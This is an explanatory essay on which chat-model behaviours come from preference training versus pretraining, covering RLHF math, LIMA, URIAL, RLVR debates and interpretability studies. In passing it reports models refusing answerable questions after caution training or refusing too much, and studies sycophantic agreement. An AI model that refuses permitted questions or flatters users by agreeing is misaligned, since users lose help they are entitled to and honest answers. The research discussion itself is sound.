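# Which behaviours of ChatGPT-style models come from preference training and which from pretraining

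## How chat models are trained, and the claim made about ChatGPT in 2022

ChatGPT and the chatbots that followed it are language models, programs that compute how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Developers train them in stages. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from web pages, books and computer code. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing a document but unreliable at answering questions. All later training is called post-training. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations, and preference training, which makes the model more likely to give answers that people prefer to the alternatives. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and people often use the two terms interchangeably.

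Users see only the finished model, whose habits could have come from any stage of training. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it wrote at length, gave both sides on political questions, and declined improper requests and questions about events after the middle of 2021. Eleven days later, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022), working at the Allen Institute for AI, published an essay, *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, that credited all four habits at least partly to RLHF. Their second claim, which has lasted longer, was that the model already had these abilities from pretraining and RLHF had only unlocked them.

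### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next. OpenAI pretrained GPT-3, its 2020 base model, on 300 billion tokens. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, says that models are now usually pretrained on 5 trillion to more than 50 trillion. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting how a document continues, not for giving a helpful reply.

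OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) illustrates the difference with the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with more prompts of the same kind, starting with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a reasonable guess at how the document continues, since a line like that on a web page may well be part of a list of exercises. InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, gave an explanation that began "People went to the moon".

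Lambert gives a newer pair of responses to the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute made by post-training that base model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models supplied the fact, but only Tülu 3 responded as if the prompt were a question.

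Supervised fine-tuning produces most of that change, using the same next-token prediction as pretraining. The model now trains on prompts followed by good answers, and only the answer tokens count toward the loss. To train InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write such answers and used about 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). But each demonstration gives the model only one acceptable answer and doesn't indicate how much worse other answers are.

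Comparisons supply that information. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks down into 6 to 36 pairs with a winner and a loser. On these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt x and an answer y and puts out a single number, r(x, y). The training fits those numbers to the rule

P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

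where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean even odds; a lead of two points means that A should win 88% of the time. The reward model is a rough instrument. Ouyang and colleagues found that it predicted the choices of its own labellers about 72% of the time, which is close to the rate (73%) at which the labellers agreed with one another.

In the last step the model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the model towards answers that score well. The aim is to maximise

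J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and E is the average over prompts and over the answers π gives to them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over the answers π now gives. The constant β sets how strongly this movement is penalised. Without the penalty, training would drift towards strange texts that the reward model wrongly scores highly, because that model was trained only on comparisons between fairly ordinary answers.

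The penalty matters for the whole dispute about unlocking. A little calculus gives the best possible model under this objective:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

In theory, preference training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, so it reweights answers that the starting model could already have given. This resembles unlocking, but the formula doesn't settle whether training brings out an ability or adds one, because a language model gives practically every string of tokens some probability. If one answer starts out a thousand times less likely than another, a reward advantage of about 7β makes them equally likely. With a small β, training can therefore turn an answer the model almost never gave into one it almost always gives. The starting model, π₀, is the one produced by supervised fine-tuning, so preference training begins with whatever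 habits the example conversations put in, and the penalty tends to preserve them.

Training methods have changed since 2022, but the objective is still in use. Many developers of open models now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which starts from the same objective but trains directly on the winning and losing answers, with no separate reward model. For mathematics and code, they add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer or runs the tests. Lambert notes that much of what is called human feedback now comes from other AI models.

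### The argument of December 2022

OpenAI had said little about how it developed ChatGPT, so Fu and colleagues inferred which earlier models it came from using model names, release dates and scattered documentation. Their argument depends on four models from the GPT-3.5 series.

| Model | Available from | Training, as Fu and colleagues reconstructed it | What they observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | Spring or summer 2022 | Large-scale training on text and code | The strongest of the series on many benchmarks; picks up a task well from examples in the prompt |
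| text-davinci-002 | May or June 2022 | Supervised tuning of code-davinci-002 | Better with a bare instruction, worse with examples |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | RLHF | Longer answers; some of the skill with examples returns |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | RLHF on dialogue | The four habits; little response to examples |

Their first inference compares the last three models in the table. All three had learned from instructions, and the most prominent difference between text-davinci-002 and its two successors was RLHF, so they concluded that the new behaviours must mostly come from RLHF. These behaviours included balanced answers on matters such as political events, and informative answers so long that a user had to ask for one sentence to get one. The models also refused improper questions, which they attributed to RLHF together with a content filter. They were most impressed by the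 refusal of questions outside the model's knowledge. They believed that nobody had written a rule for this and that it had little to do with the original purpose of RLHF, yet the model seemed to separate questions within its knowledge from those outside it.

Their second inference was that the training after pretraining was too small to have created the model's abilities, so it must have triggered abilities that were already there. OpenAI had reported using about 77,000 prompts to train InstructGPT: 13,000 with demonstrations, 33,000 with rankings, and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Pretraining covered hundreds of billions of tokens. Their other evidence was Flan-PaLM, a Google model whose instruction tuning took 0.4% as much computation as its pretraining.

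OpenAI had made the same point a little more carefully in January of that year. It wrote that one way to think of the process was that it "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but which prompting could not easily reach. It added that the procedure had a limited ability to teach new ones, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues give figures that support the compute part of this claim. Supervised tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one such unit is a quadrillion operations a second for a day) and reinforcement learning took 60, against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. These figures support the claim that the procedure had a limited ability to teach new capabilities, but not the stronger claim that it could teach none.

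The count of 77,000 is somewhat too low, because the rankings alone yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, but on any count the tuning data is tiny beside the pretraining data. Its size limits how much a model can learn from it, but doesn't show what the model learned. The inference from size is persuasive for factual knowledge, since nobody can write the contents of an encyclopaedia into a few tens of thousands of sample answers. It is much less persuasive for a habit, because a modest number of examples could plausibly teach a model a short rule it had never followed, such as "Decline if the question concerns anything after June 2021".

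The premise that post-training is much smaller than pretraining still holds for data, but the gap in computation has narrowed a great deal. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) gives the pretraining mix of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute, as 22.4 terabytes, against 939,000 supervised samples, 378,000 preference samples and 29,900 samples for the final reinforcement learning. For computation, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the training of the 32-billion-parameter base model at roughly 43,000 GPU-days. Lambert gives 28 days on 224 GPUs for the extended reinforcement-learning run of its successor, Olmo 3.1, which is about a seventh as much for one stage of post-training. Much of that run used checkable rewards, so it isn't preference training in the narrow sense, but one can no longer say that post-training in general is too small to teach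 anything.

Fu and colleagues were open about how much of this was conjecture. When they wrote, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT were less than a month old, and standard benchmarks were awkward to run on ChatGPT because it was not available through OpenAI's API. They based their comparisons on the community's collective experience, which they called "not very statistically strict". In a list of questions at the end, they graded their own claims and rated the unlocking claim a "strong hypothesis", one step below a conclusion. Later writers have often repeated the claim without the grade, especially since 2023, when other researchers named a broader version of it the superficial alignment hypothesis.

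### Why two released models do not isolate RLHF

The table of models can't be read as an experiment with one change at each step. Text-davinci-002 represents the model before RLHF, but as Fu and colleagues noted, OpenAI had tuned it partly on model outputs that human annotators had picked out as good, so it had already learned from human preferences by a different method. The row above it is also uncertain, because Fu and colleagues call code-davinci-002 the base model in one place and say in another that OpenAI had very likely tuned it on instructions.

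Users noticed that text-davinci-002 kept giving nearly the same answer to open-ended prompts, a narrowing known as mode collapse, and for months many of them wrongly blamed RLHF. A footnote to OpenAI's January post had said that the models on sale used a "similar but slightly different training method", which turned out to be supervised tuning on highly rated samples, without reinforcement learning. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* found that the narrowing was stronger in that supervised model than in the RLHF models.

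ChatGPT's own supervised data raises the same difficulty for the four habits. In its launch note, OpenAI (2022) explained that human trainers wrote new conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and that it mixed these with the InstructGPT data. If a trainer playing the assistant wrote a courteous refusal or a two-sided answer on abortion, the model learned to imitate it before any reward model was used. OpenAI also acknowledged that training for caution makes a model decline questions it can answer. InstructGPT had the same kind of preference training but did not refuse much. Ouyang and colleagues had asked their labellers to put helpfulness first during training, and reported that in most cases the model followed instructions even where harm could result. Refusal therefore depends on what the trainers write and reward, not on the algorithm itself.

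Chat-style text can enter training even earlier, because developers now commonly put instructions and answers into the last part of pretraining, often called midtraining. The clearest test of the effect comes from the Chinese video company Bilibili, where Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, trained two base models of 1.9 billion parameters by the same recipe. One received a share of instruction data during the final 400 billion of its 2.8 trillion tokens, while the other had all such data filtered out. Neither had any post-training. The first averaged 64.92 on six standard tests and the second 50.61, and on grade-school maths problems they scored 28.20 and 12.59. Li and colleagues treat part of this gain as benchmark inflation, and they did not test refusals or political balance, so the result does not carry over directly to ChatGPT's habits. It shows, though,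 that a "base model" may already have been trained on a good deal of instruction data. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and worked reasoning in Olmo 3's midtraining to prepare it for post-training, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) cites findings that an instruction-data share of about 1% substantially reduces the supervised tuning a model needs later. Comparing such a base model with its chat version will understate the effect of instruction data, because the base model has already been trained on some of it.

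A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Li and colleagues needed examples of refusals for their preference training. The model assigned low probability to refusals written by people, and training on them made it refuse too much and forget other things. So they used a system prompt to get the supervised model to write its own refusals, and trained on those. The model could therefore refuse on instruction before preference training began, which is decent evidence for unlocking, at least where supervised tuning has come first. It also means that a refusal is weak evidence about the weights, since the same model might comply without its system prompt. Prompting can also account for part of the gain in helpfulness. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% when well-chosen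 examples were placed before GPT-3's request.

Some of what users took for the model's behaviour came from another program. OpenAI's launch note describes a separate moderation system that warned about or blocked certain unsafe content, and an external content filter in the chat interface. Messages produced by such a filter are not a result of the language model's training.

### The comparison that would isolate it

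Finding out what preference training does requires testing the same model after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and after preference training. Each version must get identically worded questions and the same system prompt and filter, if any are used. Any difference between the first two versions then comes from the supervised data, and any difference between the second and third comes from preference training.

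Inside OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3, GPT-3 with a good prompt, the supervised model and the RLHF model, all at the same size. Labellers' ratings rose at every step in that order. Outsiders could not make the same comparison for ChatGPT because OpenAI did not release its intermediate versions, so they probably cannot settle which of its behaviours come from which training stage. They can make the comparison with open models. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists series of checkpoints for ten models from the OLMo, Tülu and Zephyr families, most with separate versions after supervised tuning, after DPO and at the end. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) follows social bias in OLMo 2 through pretraining and midtraining as well as the later stages, which avoids the problem of instruction data in the base model.

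A base model has no chat format, so a researcher who gives it a plain sentence and gives the tuned model a formatted conversation changes both the model and the prompt format at once. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) avoided this by rewording the tuned model's prompts to match the base model's, then searched both models for the attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that lead a model to agree with a user. Heads in the later layers had practically the same effect in both versions, an average of 0.118 against 0.117 for the ten strongest. In the earlier layers, the ten strongest heads of the tuned model had more than twice the effect they had in the base model, 0.116 against 0.051. Part of the mechanism was therefore present after pretraining, and post-training strengthened another part. Because the test compared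 only the base model with the finished one, it can't show whether the supervised examples or the preference training strengthened the earlier heads.

The released checkpoints do not always come from one continuous training run. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* found a mismatch between the last midtraining checkpoint and the published base model, and suggests that this may explain some of the apparent jump at the start of post-training. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions are averages of several midtraining runs, so no single run produced the model that OLMo's developers then tuned.

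## What it means for an ability to be unlocked rather than taught

Fu and colleagues claim that RLHF unlocked ChatGPT's abilities rather than adding them. This claim requires a way to distinguish abilities the model already had from those it acquired later. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure the difference by counting how many examples, attempts or bits of extra information a base model needs to perform a task, and by comparing the internal workings of models before and after tuning.

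### How preference training reweights answers

A short derivation shows why the best possible model under preference training is a reweighted version of the starting model. For a single prompt x, the objective is a sum over every possible answer y:

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

The reweighted model, written out in full, is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

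Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x). When this expression replaces r in the objective, the π₀ terms cancel and leave

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best possible model is π* itself.

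Suppose that a model has three possible responses to a question, and that β is 1.

| Response | Starting probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse answer | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Detailed answer | 0.05 | 3 | 20.09 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Off-topic continuation | 0.35 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The products add up to 1.73, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The model used to give the detailed answer one time in twenty, and now gives it more than half the time. A user would notice a large change in behaviour, although the model has gained no new responses. The size of the change depends on β. At β = 0.5 the probability of the detailed answer rises to 0.97, while at β = 3 it rises only to 0.14 and the model still usually gives the terse answer.

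A large enough reward would do the same for an answer that started at one in a billion, so this is a less clear case of unlocking than it looks. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of attempts. So if "already there" only means "possible", every ability is already there in every model.

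A useful definition has to include how hard the ability is to reach. One measure is the number of attempts needed to get a correct answer. If a model answers correctly with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.05, twenty attempts include at least one correct answer about 64% of the time. At p = one in a billion, an even chance requires about 700 million attempts. Another measure is the information needed to pick out the answer, which is log₂(1/p) bits. This is about 4 bits for the detailed answer in the table and 30 bits for the one-in-a-billion case.

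Actual training also departs from the formula. The model learns from answers it has sampled, so training does not directly boost a good answer that the model never produces during training, however high it would have scored. Training on some prompts can also change the answers to others, because the network uses the same parameters for all prompts, while the formula treats each one separately. For example, rewarding caution on some medical questions may make the model more cautious about legal questions that no labeller saw.

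### What a thousand examples or a long prompt can do

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They reasoned that, if so, a small set of examples should be enough for this tuning. To test this, they fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model, on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no preference training. Most of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and the researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves in a uniform, helpful tone.

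Crowd workers then compared the new model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They judged its answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003. The last figure is relevant to the argument Fu and colleagues made in December 2022, which credited RLHF with text-davinci-003's long and balanced answers. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples, so choosing the examples carefully seems to have mattered more than having many of them.

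These results from 2023 show that a thousand examples can produce answers that people like, but not that the examples taught only format. LIMA's safety behaviour illustrates this. Only 13 of its training examples contained a partial or full refusal, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Those 13 examples could have brought out a tendency learned from the web, or taught a simple rule that the model then applied more widely. Zhou and colleagues give no score for the untuned model on those prompts, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour was new.

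A test without any training removes part of this ambiguity. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) left the weights of their base models alone and changed only the prompt. Their method, URIAL, places the same 1,011 tokens of text before every question. The text describes a helpful and responsible assistant, then gives three sample questions with carefully styled answers. They tried it on 1,000 instructions and had OpenAI's models grade the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

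| Base model | Base model with a plain question template | Base model with URIAL | Tuned chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 (safety 1.57) | 4.33 (4.29) | 4.47 (5.00) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 (safety 1.50) | 4.74 (4.96) | 4.67 (5.00) |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 (4.92) | 4.44 (4.75) |

For the two stronger base models, the prompt did slightly better on average than the developer's own tuning, which for Llama 2 included RLHF. The prompt did not change the weights, so the base models must already have been able to write this way. This is good evidence that tuning unlocks conversational answers rather than teaching them. Lin and colleagues accept that mathematics, coding and work as an agent may still need tuning.

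But the prompt did contain information that the base model lacked. Lin and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT and similar models often answer in lists, which they attributed to human feedback, and they wrote their sample answers in that style, with a friendly opening and a closing summary. They also based their description of the assistant on the one Meta used for Llama 2's chat version. Ordinary examples without this styling raised Llama 2 7B only to 3.18. So the base model could produce the style, but Lin and colleagues had learned which style to ask for from preference-trained models. The graders were also preference-trained models and may have favoured that style, although human judges agreed with them in about 88% of the comparisons that Lin and colleagues checked.

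### How few words carry the difference

Lin and colleagues also looked for the exact points where tuning changes an answer. They had the tuned model write a response, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. With Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the models agreed on the top token at 77.7% of positions, and the tuned model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. The tokens whose ranking changed most mostly concerned manner or safety, such as "However", "Thank", "sorry" and "cannot". Names, dates and other facts mostly appeared where the models agreed.

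Two other pairs of models gave similar results. The tuned models in these pairs, Vicuna and Mistral 7B Instruct, had only supervised fine-tuning, yet many of the same words had shifted. This is some evidence against attributing the assistant's manner specifically to RLHF.

The rate of agreement is high partly because, at every position, the base model is given everything the tuned model has written so far. Once a response begins "I'm sorry, but I", most of what follows is easy to predict, so the base model will agree with nearly all of it. Whether the response begins that way depends on only one or two tokens. The two models could therefore agree on 95% of the words in a long refusal and still respond completely differently if each wrote its own answer.

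*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) measures how much a few tokens can matter in mathematics, though not in conversation. The researchers took a 4-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen3 series and trained a copy of it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the share of correct answers rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. The mixture scored 18.4%, achieving roughly nine-tenths of the gain from training.

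The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word raised its score to 13.2%, which accounted for about a third of the gain. The base model produced all the reasoning that followed, so this part of the improvement is a very clear case of unlocking. The rest is harder to classify because it depended on particular choices that the trained model had learned. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same opening but used the base model's own top token at later points of disagreement, the score reached only 14.7%. The learned choices were few, but they nearly doubled the length of the solutions, so the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much training changed the model.

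If prompting and tuning draw on the same abilities, a base model's results with a good prompt should predict the results of its tuned version. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested this by instruction-tuning 90 models and comparing them with their base models, which were given solved examples in the prompt. The two sets of results were significantly correlated across tasks, though the tasks in the tuning data also had some influence. The researchers infer that pretraining limits what a tuned model can do. The correlation fits that view, but it would also appear if tuning improved every task by a fair amount without changing which tasks were harder.

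### Measuring the distance in bits

A thousand examples, a page of prompt and 4% of tokens are all small quantities, but they are not in the same unit. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed one. They define the complexity of a task as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. When the program may use a trained model, the definition becomes

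C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, for example solving grade-school maths problems, and δ is the target score, say 90%. The program P can use the model's weights, θ, without adding to its length. C(T_δ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score without the model. Subtracting C(T_δ | θ) from C(T_δ) gives the amount of information about the task that the model contains. Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that there are many tasks for which C(T_δ) is large and C(T_δ | θ) is small.

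The length of the shortest program is provably uncomputable, but any program that works gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs of three types. Some contained a prompt, others contained training examples on which the program fine-tuned the model before using it, and the longest contained a set of changes to the weights. The researchers compressed the prompts and examples with the model itself. A passage to which the model assigns probability p then takes up about log₂(1/p) bits, so more probable text takes fewer bits.

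The programs were very short. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems, the three base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to 72.2%. Most of that length was ordinary code. The Python script for a prompt takes 3,704 bits and the script for fine-tuning on examples takes 2,832, so at most about 1,500 bits were about mathematics. For translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. These tests used checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before OLMo's developers add instruction data in midtraining, so the models fit the term "base model" better than many others do.

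Base models needed far longer programs to reach their best possible performance. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 needed about 5 million bits to reach its maximum on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions. A smaller model, SmolLM3, needed 50 billion bits on GSM8K, or about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, the length of the program hardly mattered beyond 10,000 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible, while post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it. This is the most precise version of the unlocking claim so far. It also allows for unlocking to change the model substantially, since replacing millions of bits of instructions with a few thousand means that post-training has put a good deal of information into the weights.

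Two results complicate this picture. Post-training raised SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K from 58.4% to 82.8%, and no program the researchers tried brought the base model to that level. Either the tuned model had learned something new or the search missed a better program, and upper limits can't show which. Both models' post-training also included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which may explain part of the sharp drop in program length.

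The measure suits skills better than habits. A short instruction can make a capable model present both sides of every argument, and an equally short one can make it answer everything in rhyme. Both behaviours have low complexity given the weights, so low complexity shows that the model can behave a certain way when asked. It doesn't show whether pretraining inclined the model to do so unasked. Fu and colleagues' four behaviours are habits as well as abilities. A base model may be able to write a polite refusal but almost never do so, in which case the ability came from pretraining and the habit from later training.

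### When more tuning data keeps helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that models kept improving as they were fine-tuned on more examples. If tuning only brings out what is already there, one might expect improvement to stop after a few examples. The researchers, at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on growing sets of up to 10,000 examples, covering maths, coding, instruction following and questions that require combining two facts. Scores rose roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. The curve flattens but does not reach a ceiling within the range they tested.

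Raghavendra and colleagues then sorted Llama 3 8B's wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling with more examples. They read this as a sign that tuning improves reasoning itself, though they allow that the model may instead be learning to apply reasoning it already had.

Their comparison with LIMA is more damaging. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The maths copy solved 46.5% of the GSM8K test problems and the LIMA copy 14.7%. But when GPT-4o judged pairs of answers to the same problems, using the instructions from the LIMA experiment, it preferred the LIMA copy's pleasant, chatty answers 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's answers 0.24%. LIMA's original success was based on comparisons of this type, which casts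 doubt on how much it could reveal about anything except style.

Raghavendra and colleagues also taught a model new facts. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, where Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ends, and fine-tuned the model on a direct question about each event. They then tested it on harder questions that used the event as a first step, such as naming the father of the singer with Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. Accuracy on these rose from 12% to 37%, and from 27% to 55% in a copy that had first been trained to answer in steps. Fine-tuning can therefore add knowledge that a model can use in questions it wasn't trained on. This is still consistent with the hypothesis that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining, because a hundred facts are very few compared with what a model learns there.

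Vergara-Browne and colleagues answered the objection about rising scores in 2026 by including a target score, δ, in their definition. A task may need very little information to reach 70% and an enormous amount to reach 95%, so a short program can perform well even if scores keep improving with more data. With a program of about 150 kilobytes, the size of an ordinary image file, they brought the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to 78.4% on GSM8K, and even their largest programs did not improve much on that. This answers the objection but changes the claim. Zhou and colleagues had made a claim about where abilities come from, which could be true or false. The new version gives each task a curve relating program length to score, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program or how high a score would count as superficial. Both sides can accept the curve, but they disagree about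 its upper end, where the last few points of accuracy require most of the data.

A parallel dispute concerns reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Yue and colleagues compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after such training, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded. The trained models solved more problems at small k, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts, in one case by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made correct solutions more frequent without adding new ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a falling total can hide gains, because long training keeps reinforcing the model's favoured solutions to problems it already solves and so drives out rarer ones.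 In their runs, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early on. But a solution with a one-in-a-thousand chance would fail to appear in 256 attempts about 77% of the time, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of these problems on rare occasions. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain that new solutions are hard to acquire because the usual algorithm compares each attempt with the average of its group, so when all of them fail there is nothing to reinforce. Adding a teacher model's worked solutions to about 20 hard problems in each of three rounds raised success within 256 attempts by 9.8 points over the base models, but that is partly teaching by example. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) provides some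 internal evidence for new abilities, identifying 13 features of a model's activity that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end. On balance, ordinary reinforcement learning seems mostly to make existing solutions more reliable, which is also the view in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), while adding a smaller number of new ones that a total score can easily miss.

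### What changes inside the model

All these tests measure a model's output. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) instead compared the internal activity of base and tuned models, looking at factual knowledge, truth, refusal and confidence. They mainly studied three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: Meta's base model, Meta's finished Instruct model, and a version to which the Allen Institute had given only supervised fine-tuning. The two organisations tuned the base model separately, so the supervised version is not an earlier stage of the Instruct model. The comparison can therefore show what tuning leaves unchanged, but it can't isolate the effect of preference training.

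To locate knowledge, Du and colleagues used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked the model whether each was true. While the model processed the false statement, they replaced its internal activity at one layer and one word with the activity recorded for the true statement. If the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that location carried some of the relevant knowledge. They repeated this for every layer and word to make a map for each model. Correlations between the maps of the base and Instruct models ranged from 0.98 to nearly 1.00 on seven sets of statements, and those between the base and supervised models from 0.979 to 0.998. One of the sets, made up of facts from the supervised tuning data, gave the same result.

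The maps are fairly coarse, because Du and colleagues set all the weaker effects to zero and rounded the others to tenths, and individual points still differed by as much as 0.5. They also found that moving activity from the base model into the tuned model nearly always worked, but the reverse often failed. Tuning had kept the old way of representing facts and developed additional ones. This supports the view that factual knowledge comes mainly from pretraining, and fits the earlier argument that a few tens of thousands of examples are too few to supply it.

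The results for truth were even clearer. A model's activity at a given layer is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Du and colleagues averaged the points for true statements, averaged those for false statements, and took the line from one average to the other as the model's truth direction. The directions in the three versions of Llama were very similar. When tested on the Instruct model's activity, a simple classifier built on the base model's direction sorted true from false statements with accuracy within 4 percentage points of one built on the Instruct model's own direction. On statements about cities it was slightly better, at 95.9% against 94.7%. Pushing the tuned models' activity along the base model's direction also changed their "TRUE" and "FALSE" answers about as effectively as pushing it along their own. So a base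 model already has an internal distinction between true and false statements, at least for simple facts, and post-training leaves it largely in place.

Refusal was different. Du and colleagues used the same method to find a refusal direction from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and the base model's direction had little similarity to that of either tuned model. The base model opened with a refusal on 21% of harmful requests, compared with 99% for the supervised version and 98% for the Instruct model. When they applied the base model's direction to the tuned models, it produced refusals of 85% of harmless requests in the supervised version but only 8% in the Instruct model, whose own direction produced refusals every time. In smaller tests on Qwen and Gemma models, the base direction also had limited effect after tuning.

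This is evidence that the mechanism of refusal in a finished chat model, unlike its knowledge of facts, comes largely from post-training. Pretraining evidently contributed something too, since the base model already refuses one harmful request in five. The low similarity may also arise because the two directions don't represent quite the same thing. In a model that seldom refuses, the difference between harmful and harmless requests may mostly reflect their subject matter. The supervised version reached 99% without any preference training, so example conversations alone can be enough to make a model refuse almost every plainly harmful request.

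The last comparison was of confidence, the probability a model gives to the tokens it chooses. Tuned models are often more confident than their base models, and less well calibrated. One possible explanation was a change in entropy neurons, a small group of units in the last layers that make the model's predictions sharper or flatter without changing which token is most likely. Du and colleagues identified ten in each model and found that they were largely the same before and after tuning, with very similar weights. These neurons therefore don't explain the change in confidence, and Du and colleagues leave its cause as an open problem.

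## Longer and more informative answers

Fu and colleagues credited four habits to RLHF, listing informative answers first. Their evidence was mostly the length of the answers. But "informative" can mean long, rich in relevant detail, or factually correct, and an answer can have any one of these qualities without the others.

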